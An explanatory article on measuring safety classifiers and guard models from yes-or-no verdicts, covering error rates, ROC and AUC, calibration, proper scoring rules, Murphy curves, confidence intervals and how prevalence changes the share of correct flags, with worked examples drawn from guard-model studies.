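# Evaluating classifiers from yes-or-no outputs: what can be measured, what can be estimated, and what withheld scores cost

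## Scores, verdicts and the two error rates

A binary classifier is a program that sorts inputs into two classes. Spam filters sort e-mails, and screening tests sort patients. Safety classifiers sort prompts, chatbot answers and social media posts into harmful and harmless. Companies that run AI chatbots often place a safety classifier between the user and the chatbot, where it can block harmful requests and answers. A classifier in that position is called a guard model, or guardrail. It usually computes a graded number for each input, but with many guard models, outsiders see only the yes-or-no decision based on that number.

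An outside evaluator typically has a set of test inputs, each labeled harmful or harmless, and a service that returns "flag" or "pass" for each one. Counting how often these verdicts match the labels shows part of how good the classifier is. The rest depends on the score that the service withholds, and what the evaluator can work out about that score depends on assumptions.

### From score to verdict

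The classifier gives each input a *score*, and a higher score means that it treats the input as more likely to be harmful. It flags the input if the score is above a *threshold*. The resulting flag or pass is the *verdict*. With a threshold of 0.5, prompts that score 0.51 and 0.98 get the same verdict.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a study of guard models for text and images, converted scores between 0 and 100 into yes-or-no verdicts. Where a benchmark came with a separate validation set, the researchers picked the threshold that gave the best verdicts on that set. Some guard models output only yes or no, so the researchers had no threshold to pick and used those verdicts unchanged.

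A score need not be a probability. LLaDA-Guard, a guard model from *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), estimates how likely a text would be if it were unsafe and how likely it would be if it were safe, then subtracts the logarithm of the second from the logarithm of the first. The resulting score can be any real number, and the default threshold is 0. If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, the logistic function converts the score into a probability that the text is unsafe. The function preserves order and maps 0 to 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 on the probability gives the same verdicts as a threshold of 0 on the score.

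Most guard models built on large language models generate the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is only the probability the model assigned to that word. In *TWGuard*, a study of guard models for Taiwanese users, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) recovered scores from these probabilities. They could do so because they ran open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. A customer who receives only the word gets a verdict with the threshold already applied. If the model always outputs the more likely of the two words, that threshold is one half.

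### Four counts and two rates

Comparing verdicts with labels sorts the test inputs into four groups. A harmful input is a *true positive* if the classifier flags it and a *false negative* if it doesn't. A harmless input is a *false positive* if the classifier flags it and a *true negative* if it doesn't.

Chu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model, on 665 Taiwanese prompts, of which 133 were harmful and 532 harmless. It missed 58 of the harmful prompts and flagged 14 of the harmless ones. That makes 75 true positives, 58 false negatives, 14 false positives and 518 true negatives. Two rates summarise the four counts:

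- The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags: 75/133, or 0.56.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags: 14/532, or 0.026.

A classifier can fail by missing harm or by raising a false alarm. The miss rate is 1 − TPR, here 0.44, and the false alarm rate is the FPR.

*Prevalence* is the share of inputs that are truly harmful, here 133/665, or 20%. Evaluators often choose this number. Chu and colleagues set it at 20%, although harmful prompts made up only 7.18% of their full collection, and they had generated about half of those to fill gaps. The choice does not affect the TPR or the FPR, because each is calculated within a single class, but it does affect how likely a flagged input is to be harmful, as the following example shows.

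The running example is a hypothetical guard model that flags 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, so its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.05. If half of all prompts are harmful, about 95% of its flags are correct. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, only about 15% are correct, because false alarms from the many harmless prompts outnumber the correct flags.

An FPR of 5% is realistic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts meant to make an AI system break its safety rules), tested each detector at false-positive budgets of 5% and 1%. The researchers set the thresholds using only harmless prompts, which is enough to fix an FPR. The TPR of 0.90 is more optimistic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open-weight guard models on 13 safety and security datasets and found average FPRs between 0.06 and 0.10, close to the example,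 but average TPRs of only 0.41 to 0.54. A higher TPR is possible when the test data resembles the training data. The guard model that Chu and colleagues trained on Taiwanese prompts reached a TPR of 0.94 and an FPR of 0.002 on held-out prompts from the same collection.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each threshold produces one pair of rates, (FPR, TPR), called the classifier's *operating point*. The example guard operates at (0.05, 0.90). Lowering the threshold can add flags but never removes any, so both rates rise or stay the same. Moving the threshold from above the highest score to below the lowest traces the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* from (0, 0), where the classifier flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. Sameni (2026) points out in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* that, for a trained classifier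 and a fixed test set, only the threshold can vary, and it determines all four counts.

The guard model Qwen3Guard has three possible outputs: "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". Chu and colleagues evaluated it twice, once counting "controversial" as a flag and once as a pass, which gave two operating points on such a curve. Counting it as a flag caught more harmful prompts, but the FPR was 0.039, about three times as high as when it counted as a pass.

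The *AUC* is the area under the ROC curve. It is 1 if every harmful input scores above every harmless one, and 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to harm. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half, which is the definition in *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026). As the threshold falls, the curve moves one step to the right each time the threshold passes a harmless input, and the curve's height at that step is the share of harmful inputs with higher scores. Averaging these heights over all the harmless inputs gives both the area under the curve and the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful input scores higher.

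Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so the AUC is 0.75. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged.

### Scores as probabilities

If a score is meant as a probability, its size matters as well as its rank. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among prompts with a score of 0.8, for example, about 80% should turn out to be harmful. Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful, because a program that gives every prompt a score equal to the prevalence is perfectly calibrated but does not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore pair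 calibration with *sharpness*, which for a yes-or-no outcome is how close the predicted probabilities are to 0 or 1.

Researchers usually measure the calibration of guard models by the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by the model's confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Among those that classify prompts, the best had an average error of 14.4%, and several models gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%. A model could be poorly calibrated even when its verdicts were good. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard reached 92.8% on F1, a common summary of verdict quality, but had a calibration error of 34.9%.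 Lek and colleagues report somewhat lower errors for newer models, with 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard.

A *proper scoring rule* grades stated probabilities so that forecasters get the best expected grade by stating the probability they believe. It is *strictly* proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected grade. (Here "scoring" refers to the forecaster's grade, not the classifier's score.) The best-known example is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with harmful coded as 1 and harmless as 0. Lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with first seeking, in 1950, a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

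Suppose that a prompt has a 70% chance of being harmful. Stating a probability q brings an expected penalty of

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The honest answer, 0.7, has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for answering 0.5. If the rule used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the honest answer's expected penalty would be 0.42 and that of a false claim of certainty only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Baranovski recounts that Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of misclassification losses over many thresholds.

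### Two sets of scores behind the same verdicts

The example guard now classifies 30 test prompts, 10 harmful and 20 harmless. It flags nine of the harmful prompts and one of the harmless ones, which matches its rates of 0.90 and 0.05. The table gives two invented sets of scores that each produce these verdicts at a threshold of 0.5.

| Prompts | Verdict | Score in set A | Score in set B |
|---|---|---|---|
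| 9 harmful | flag | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 1 harmless | flag | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 harmful | pass | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 19 harmless | pass | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The two mistakes in set A have scores just on the wrong side of the threshold, while in set B the guard gives its most confident scores to the inputs it gets wrong.

There are 200 ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one. The scores in set A put 199 of these pairs in the right order, all except the pair made up of the missed harmful prompt and the false alarm. The scores in set B get 171 pairs right, those that match one of the nine flagged harmful prompts with one of the 19 harmless prompts that passed, and get the other 29 wrong. The AUC is therefore 0.995 for set A and 0.855 for set B. The Brier scores differ more, at 0.023 for set A and 0.249 for set B. Assigning every prompt a probability of one third, the prevalence in this test, would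 give a Brier score of 0.222, so the scores in set B are worse as probabilities than that constant value.

The difference matters once someone moves the threshold. At 0.6, the guard with set A still catches nine harmful prompts and no longer raises its one false alarm, while the guard with set B catches no harmful prompts and still raises the false alarm. At 0.4, the guard with set A catches the tenth harmful prompt without adding false alarms, while the guard with set B flags all 20 harmless prompts and still misses the tenth harmful one. An evaluator who sees only the original 30 verdicts cannot tell which guard produced them.

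### Three kinds of missing information

The evaluator in this example has labels but no scores. Vendors of commercial products often withhold scores. Faulkner and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, observe that commercial guardrails are often proprietary services that expose only their decisions. The evaluator can still compute the four counts and the two rates, which require only verdicts and labels, but can't distinguish set A from set B.

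A separate problem is that an unknown threshold makes two operating points hard to compare, even though an evaluator can measure each one without knowing it. Suppose a rival guard has an FPR of 0.01 and a TPR of 0.75. It may be a better classifier than the example guard, a worse one, or the same classifier with a stricter threshold. Likewise, if a vendor moves the threshold between two tests, the evaluator may mistake the shift for a change in the classifier. The problem can arise even when scores are available. *Beyond AUROC* could only approximate the original test conditions for its comparison with an earlier detector, MTK, because MTK's release did not include the procedure for setting the threshold.

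Missing labels affect the basic counts more than missing scores do. Privacy rules and contracts often forbid anyone to read what users type into a deployed system, and Faulkner and colleagues describe settings in which even another AI model may not read it. Without labels, an observer of the 30 prompts sees only ten flags and 20 passes, the same totals a flawless classifier would produce if ten of the prompts were harmful. Scores would not solve this, because calculating the AUC or the Brier score also requires labels.

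Even when a dataset has labels, they can track the wrong thing. *Beyond AUROC* checked two public collections of attack prompts by hand and found that the labels did not reliably track harm that someone could act on. It therefore interpreted its own TPR as the share of attack prompts detected, not the share of harmful outputs prevented.

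## Why scoring rules and the area under the curve need scores

The guards behind sets A and B return the same 30 verdicts but differ widely in their Brier scores and AUCs. The verdicts come from a single threshold, while both measures depend on how the classifier would sort the same inputs at all other thresholds. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a method for comparing forecasters that covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. One method can cover both because a proper scoring rule adds up the losses from many such choices, one for each threshold.

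### A charge at every threshold

A classifier gives each input a score p, meant as the probability that the input is harmful, and comparing p with a threshold c between 0 and 1 gives a verdict. The loss is 0 for a correct verdict, 2c for a false positive, and 2(1 − c) for a miss.

If a false positive has a cost of 2c and a miss has a cost of 2(1 − c), the right threshold is c. For an input with probability p of being harmful, flagging has an expected cost of 2c(1 − p) and passing has an expected cost of 2(1 − c)p, so flagging has the lower expected cost whenever p is greater than c. At c = 0.1, for example, a miss has a cost of 1.8 and a false positive 0.2, so someone with these costs should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful.

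The next step is to average the charges over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An input with score p gets a flag at every threshold below p and a pass at every threshold above it. If the input is harmless, the flags are the errors, and their average cost is

∫₀ᵖ 2c dc = p².

If the input is harmful, the passes are the errors, and their average cost is

∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)².

Both results equal the squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is the Brier score. A harmful prompt with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01, because its verdict is wrong only at thresholds above 0.9, where misses carry little weight. A harmless prompt with a score of 0.6 adds 0.36.

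Other proper scoring rules give the thresholds different weights. Multiplying each charge by 1/(2c(1 − c)) changes it to 1/(1 − c) for a false positive and 1/c for a miss. The integrals are then −ln(1 − p) for a harmless input and −ln p for a harmful one. This is the *log score*, or log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome. Its weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1, and a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 0.5. The Brier score and the log score can therefore rank the same forecasts differently, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes.

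Apart from technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes has this form, with its own non-negative weights. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) gives a version that needs no continuity assumptions. The form also explains why no other number can do better on average than the true probability, which leads to the verdict with the lowest expected penalty at each threshold. If the classifier gives 0.5 to the earlier prompt with a 70% chance of being harmful, the verdict changes only at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, where the prompt passes but should be flagged. The extra expected penalty at such a threshold c is 2(0.7 − c), which adds up to 0.04 over the whole interval. This is the difference between the expected penalties of 0.25 and 0.21 calculated earlier.

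Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the integral to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and credit Schervish with recognising that it is taken over decisions with different losses. They assign losses of c and 1 − c to the two errors, half the losses used here. The Brier score is then twice their average loss. Their appendix proves this, but the theorem in their main text omits the factor of 2.

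*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) applies the decomposition to classifiers whose scores are withheld. To calculate the penalty at one threshold, an evaluator needs only the label and whether the score exceeds that threshold. A yes-or-no output shows whether the score exceeds a single threshold. Plaud and colleagues cover the rest of the range by drawing thresholds at random, which works only if the evaluator can set them.

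### Murphy curves

Plotting the average charge against the threshold gives a *Murphy curve*, where lower is better. Ehm and colleagues proposed the plot in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) and named it after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who had drawn similar diagrams in the 1970s. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues point out in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2023) that the area under a Murphy curve is the Brier score. They also note that its height at 0.5 is the error rate, because at that threshold a false positive and a miss each carry a charge of 1.

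The table gives some heights of the Murphy curves for the two sets of scores behind the 30 verdicts.

| Threshold | Average charge, set A | Average charge, set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.320 |
| 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.573 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.6 | 0.027 | 0.307 |
| 0.8 | 0.013 | 0.187 |
| All thresholds (Brier score) | 0.023 | 0.249 |

The curves meet between 0.45 and 0.55, and the evaluator's verdicts come from that range. The two guards are equally useful to a user for whom misses and false positives matter about the same. Set B does far worse between 0.05 and 0.45 and between 0.55 and 0.95.

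If one classifier's curve is never higher than another's, that classifier is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. Set A has this advantage over set B. Dimitriadis and colleagues found a real case in solar flare forecasts, where the curve of the US weather agency NOAA lay below that of the Korean Space Weather Agency. When two curves cross, the ranking depends on the scoring rule's weights. An evaluator who has only verdicts from one known threshold has one point on each curve, so they can't tell whether the curves cross.

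If the threshold is unknown, even that point is missing. The evaluator can still choose costs for false positives and false negatives and calculate the loss to a user who relies on the verdicts. The result lies on the Murphy curve only if those costs happen to match the vendor's threshold.

### Grading verdicts as probabilities

Nothing stops an evaluator from coding each flag as a probability of 1 and each pass as a probability of 0, and then calculating a Brier score. Every correct verdict gets a penalty of 0 and every wrong one a penalty of 1, so the result is the error rate. For the example guard, with a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 0.05 and equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it is

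0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

This is the Brier score of an imaginary classifier that gives the same verdicts with complete certainty. The real guard's Brier score may be much better or much worse.

If verdicts are treated as probabilities of 1 and 0, a single wrong verdict makes the average log score infinite, because its penalty is −ln 0. An evaluator can avoid this by coding the verdicts as 0.99 and 0.01, which gives the example guard a log score of 0.355. Coding them as 0.999 and 0.001 gives 0.519. The guard's verdicts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the evaluator's arbitrary choice of coding.

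Infinite log scores also occur with real probabilities. In the solar flare data, the Korean forecast had a better Brier score than a rival from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log score was infinite and the rival's was 0.587. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who called the value judgment behind such penalties "unacceptable". If a classifier really outputs 0 or 1, an infinite penalty is at least based on its actual output. But when a guard reports only a flag and hides a score of 0.6, treating the flag as a probability of 1 penalizes the guard for a certainty that its score did not express.

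The error rate at a threshold of 0.5 is a proper scoring rule with all its weight on one threshold, but it is not strictly proper. For the earlier prompt with a 70% chance of being harmful, a classifier that gives the honest score of 0.7 flags the prompt and has a 30% chance of being wrong. A classifier that gives 0.51 or 0.99 also flags it and has the same chance of being wrong. The honest score therefore minimizes the expected error rate, but so does any other score above 0.5.

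At other thresholds, the plain error rate is not even proper. With a threshold of 0.8, an honest score of 0.7 leads to a pass, which is wrong 70% of the time. Raising the score to 0.9 would cut the expected error to 30%. To make the rule proper, the evaluator has to weight a false positive by 1.6 and a miss by 0.4, which requires knowing the threshold.

### How far the Brier score can range

If the vendor of the example guard says that its scores are probabilities and its threshold is 0.5, the verdicts put limits on the Brier score. Each verdict places the hidden score in the upper or lower half of the scale, and the label then determines the smallest and largest possible penalty. The shares below again assume that half of the prompts are harmful.

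| Group | Share of prompts | Hidden score | Smallest penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 45% | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| False negatives | 5% | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| False positives | 2.5% | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| True negatives | 47.5% | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The Brier score is lowest if the guard assigns a probability of 1 to its verdict whenever it is right and barely above 0.5 whenever it is wrong. Only the 7.5% of prompts with wrong verdicts then add a penalty, and the score is about 0.075 × 0.25, or 0.019. The score is highest if the guard assigns a probability of 1 to its wrong verdicts and barely above 0.5 to its right ones, which gives about 0.075 + 0.925 × 0.25, or 0.306.

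A program that gives every prompt a probability of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, which lies inside this range. So although 92.5% of the guard's verdicts are correct, they do not establish that its probabilities are better than a constant 0.5. More data or a lower error rate would not change this, because the limits for an error rate e are e/4 and (1 + 3e)/4, and 0.25 lies between them unless the verdicts are all right or all wrong. The guard's log score is 0.052 at best and infinite at worst, while a constant 0.5 scores 0.693. If the vendor also keeps the threshold secret, the Brier score range widens to 0.017–0.55.

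The worst case is an odd classifier that few evaluators would expect to meet. Assuming that the scores are calibrated excludes it and sharply narrows the range, to between 0.038 and 0.069. A guard reaches the upper limit if it gives one score to all flagged prompts and another to all passed prompts, each equal to the share of harmful prompts in its group. A guard reaches the lower limit if its scores are all 0, 1 or very close to 0.5. Most of the uncertainty in the original range therefore comes from not knowing the calibration. Assuming good calibration would be rash for guard models, because Liu and colleagues measured large calibration errors in them. They needed the models' probabilities to measure those errors.

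### What verdicts can test about calibration

Knowing the threshold allows one check on calibration. If the scores are calibrated, the share of harmful inputs must be above the threshold among flagged inputs and no higher than the threshold among passed inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, more than half of the flagged inputs must be harmful, and no more than half of the passed inputs can be.

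With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the example guard passes the check easily: 95% of its flagged prompts and 10% of its passed prompts are harmful. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, the same guard fails, because only about 15% of its flags are correct and calibrated scores would require more than 50%. An evaluator can therefore tell from the verdicts alone that the scores are not calibrated for that mix of prompts. Since the result depends on the prevalence, to check calibration in deployment an evaluator needs a test set with a realistic share of harmful prompts, or has to reweight the results.

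Passing the check proves much less. Sets A and B both pass, since in each set nine of the ten flagged prompts and one of the 20 unflagged prompts are harmful, yet the prompt with the highest score in set B is harmless. For the example guard with equal classes, the expected calibration error could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.54. It would be 0 if every verdict had a confidence of 92.5%, and would approach 0.54 in the worst case for the Brier score.

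The same condition at a threshold c does not guarantee that a model supports the best decisions there, though *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it is enough, even if the model is miscalibrated elsewhere. Suppose a guard with a threshold of 0.5 flags four harmless prompts that score 0.6 and six harmful ones that score 0.9. The harmful share is 60%, which is above the threshold, but raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove all four false positives and keep every correct flag. The condition shows only that acting on the flags is better than treating all the flagged inputs as harmless, and that passing the rest is better than flagging them all.

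### The AUC that software computes from verdicts

The AUC requires less than the Brier score because it depends only on the order of the scores. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, notes that it therefore does not measure calibration. Byrne also shows that the AUC is not a proper scoring rule in general. In the counterexample, the first two of four events occur together with probability 1/2, the third occurs alone with probability 7/16, and the fourth occurs alone with probability 1/16. Ranking the events by their true probabilities gives an expected AUC of 31/48, but moving the third event to the top raises it to 33/48. This problem does not arise if the events are independent or if the forecaster knows in advance how many will occur.

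Verdicts do not supply even the order, except between a flagged input and a passed one. Statistical software nevertheless returns an AUC when a user enters verdicts in place of scores. It treats them as scores of 1 and 0, which creates a great many ties, and counts each tie as half. For the example guard, a random pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt falls into one of these cases:

- The guard flags only the harmful prompt, with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The pair counts as 1.
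- The guard gives both the same verdict, with probability 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14. The pair counts as one half.
- The guard flags only the harmless prompt, with probability 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The pair counts as 0.

The total is 0.855 + 0.07 = 0.925. In general, the total is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, the average of the TPR and the share of harmless inputs that pass. On a plot, it is the area under two straight lines, one from (0, 0) to the operating point and one from there to (1, 1).

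*ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) derived this formula and tested common software on a dataset of 169 cases. Four R packages, Python's scikit-learn, SAS and one Stata command all gave 0.604, which counts ties as half. Another Stata command gave 0.364 because it counted only pairs in which the positive case had the strictly higher value, which is equivalent to multiplying the TPR by the share of negatives that pass. The way ties are counted can reverse a ranking. If guard A catches 99% of harmful prompts and passes 60% of harmless ones, while guard B catches 78% and passes 80%, guard A ranks higher when ties count as half (0.795 to 0.790), but guard B ranks higher when ties count as nothing (0.624 to 0.594).

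Counting ties as half is sensible when a classifier really gives two inputs the same score, but here most of the ties exist only because the service has hidden the scores that would break them. The software returns 0.925 for both set A and set B, although their true AUCs are 0.995 and 0.855. The software's result also changes with the threshold, although the true AUC does not depend on it. For set B, verdicts at a threshold of 0.4 would give 0.45, and verdicts at 0.6 would give 0.475.

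Muschelli lists medical and other studies that report AUCs for yes-or-no predictors and use them to choose between predictors. Comparing such an AUC with one calculated from another classifier's scores is misleading. Muschelli instead proposes picking the best threshold for the classifier with scores and comparing the resulting error rates with those of the yes-or-no predictor.

### The dispute over AUC and proper scores

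Statisticians disagree about whether the AUC is a good summary. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) argued that it evaluates different classifiers by different standards. If each user sets the best threshold for their own costs, the AUC corresponds to an average loss over many possible costs, but the classifier's own scores determine how much weight each cost gets. A classifier with many scores near 0.9 is evaluated mainly at thresholds near 0.9, while another might be evaluated mainly near 0.2. In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) object that the seriousness of an error depends on the problem, not the classifier. Their alternative, the H-measure, also averages losses over thresholds but uses the same weights for every classifier being compared.

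Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, replied that the right measure depends on how users choose the threshold. They averaged the same charges, 2c and 2(1 − c), over all costs and varied the method of choosing:

- If the threshold stays at 0.5 whatever the costs, the average loss is the error rate.
- If users set the threshold equal to c, the average loss is the Brier score.
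- If users choose what share of inputs to flag, and flag a larger share when misses are more costly, the average loss is 1/3 − π(1 − π)(2·AUC − 1), where π is the prevalence. A higher AUC then always means a lower loss.

Which model is better can depend on how users set the threshold. In their example, a naive Bayes model had a higher AUC than a decision tree (0.791 against 0.671) but a worse Brier score (0.328 against 0.231). The tree was better for users who set the threshold equal to c, whose average loss is the Brier score. The naive Bayes model was better for users who chose a share of cases to flag, with a loss of 0.188 against 0.248 for the tree.

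On either view, a user who can move the threshold needs more than one set of verdicts. A moderation team that can review only 2% of posts has to find the 2% with the highest scores, and verdicts do not rank the posts within the flagged group. A company that adjusts its threshold to the cost of errors needs scores that work as probabilities. For a customer who must accept the vendor's threshold, verdicts are enough to calculate the average loss, because the result for fixed thresholds applies. With equal classes, the example guard's loss is 0.10 − 0.05c, which averages 0.075 over all values of c.

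Flores, Schiff and colleagues make a similar distinction. They recommend the AUC when a limited budget makes decisions depend on one another, and the Brier or log score when each decision is independent and the threshold is uncertain. They consider the second situation the most common in practice, but found that few researchers evaluate for it when they surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences with the help of a language model. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% used proper scoring rules.

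One objection to the Brier score is that it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Flores, Schiff and colleagues address this with a version that averages only over a plausible range. They tested it on models of breast cancer risk, where published advice on when to offer a preventive drug puts the threshold between 1.66% and 3%. Of the four models they compared, the one they had tuned for a threshold of 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the lowest average loss within that range.

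Narrowing the range also reduces what an evaluator needs to know. For a score outside the range, the evaluator needs to know only whether it is above or below the range. If the range shrinks to a single threshold and the vendor uses that threshold, the evaluator needs only the verdicts and labels.

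## What can be measured directly from verdicts

To evaluate a classifier soundly, a customer who has to accept the vendor's threshold needs error counts, margins of error, a realistic prevalence and a view on how bad each kind of error is.

### Running the test

The evaluator needs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and should label both before looking at any verdicts. The relative sizes of the two sets need not match real traffic. The evaluator sends each prompt to the service once, with the settings customers use, and should decide in advance how to count timeouts and other replies that are neither "flag" nor "pass".

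The result holds only for the version tested. Some guards are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they protect. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept the probes and their thresholds fixed while updating the underlying models. In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. Counting flags on harmless prompts would reveal this failure, but the AUC would not. Vendors may not announce updates, so it makes sense to resend a fixed set of harmless prompts at regular intervals.

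### Margins of error and sample sizes

Chu and colleagues measured a TPR of 0.56 for Llama Guard 3 on 133 harmful prompts and an FPR of 0.026 on 532 harmless prompts. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.48 to 0.65 for the TPR and 0.014 to 0.044 for the FPR. These are exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, so each contains every true rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower.

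Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many prompts. If the example guard catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts, the interval for its TPR is 0.82 to 0.95. If it catches 900 of 1,000, the interval is 0.88 to 0.92. Measuring an FPR of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 harmless prompts. The supply of harmful examples is usually what limits precision. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives a margin of about 8.5 percentage points for 100 labeled positives and a true detection rate near 0.85, and warns that finding 100 positives may be the main difficulty when violations are rare.

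A guard that raises no false alarms in a test may still have an FPR above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n harmless prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. If none of 3,000 harmless prompts raises a false alarm, the upper limit on the FPR is about 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to harmful chatbot answers. With no harmful answers observed, a limit of 1% requires 299 answers, 0.1% requires 2,995, and 0.01% requires 29,956.

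To pass such a test reliably, a guard's true FPR has to be well below the limit. A guard with a true FPR of 0.05% would produce no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts only 22% of the time. A single false alarm raises the upper limit to about 0.16%, and the evaluator would have needed about 4,740 prompts to keep it at 0.1%. The evaluator has to fix the sample size beforehand, because adding prompts until the limit is low enough makes the stated confidence wrong.

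Papers on guard models often omit the confidence interval. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports an FPR of 0.42%, based on one false alarm among 238 harmless prompts. The exact confidence interval runs from 0.01% to 2.3%. The guard is still a large improvement over the paper's baseline, which flagged 85 of the same prompts, but its own FPR is uncertain by a factor of about 200.

All these calculations treat prompts as independent draws, but test sets often contain many variants of the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones. A test with no false alarms then supports an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of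 about 0.34% instead of 0.1%. Kaur considers this a rough guide and recommends reporting both the exact interval and one from a model of the clustering. Sending 300 prompts ten times each also produces 3,000 verdicts, but the repeats add very little information about other prompts.

The interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a guard always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, its error rates on a fixed list can be calculated exactly from counts, with no sampling error. The intervals above are for the wider population, which is usually what a customer cares about.

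### From the test set to real traffic

Suppose the example guard, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, screens 10,000 prompts of which 1% are harmful. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful prompts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 90 of its 585 flags are correct, or 15.4%. With π for the prevalence, the share of correct flags, known as *precision*, is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

| Prevalence | Share of prompts flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Share of passed prompts that are harmful |
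|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 94.7% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 66.7% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15.4% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |

When harm is rare, precision depends heavily on the FPR, so a wide interval for the FPR leaves precision very uncertain. The guard in *COGNIT-Guard* caught 363 of 369 harmful prompts. At a prevalence of 1%, 70% of its flags would be correct if its FPR were the measured value, 99% if it were at the lower end of the interval, and 30% if it were at the upper end.

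The conversion assumes that the TPR and the FPR stay the same when the mix changes. This holds if the harmful and harmless prompts in real traffic each resemble their counterparts in the test. Medical researchers have long known that this assumption can fail. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing clear hospital cases with orthopedic patients, the test detects 97% of infections and clears 97% of the uninfected. In the general population, which includes more borderline cases, the figures are 72% and 92%. At a prevalence of 10%, 78% of positive results would be correct using the study's figures, but only 50% using those for the general population.

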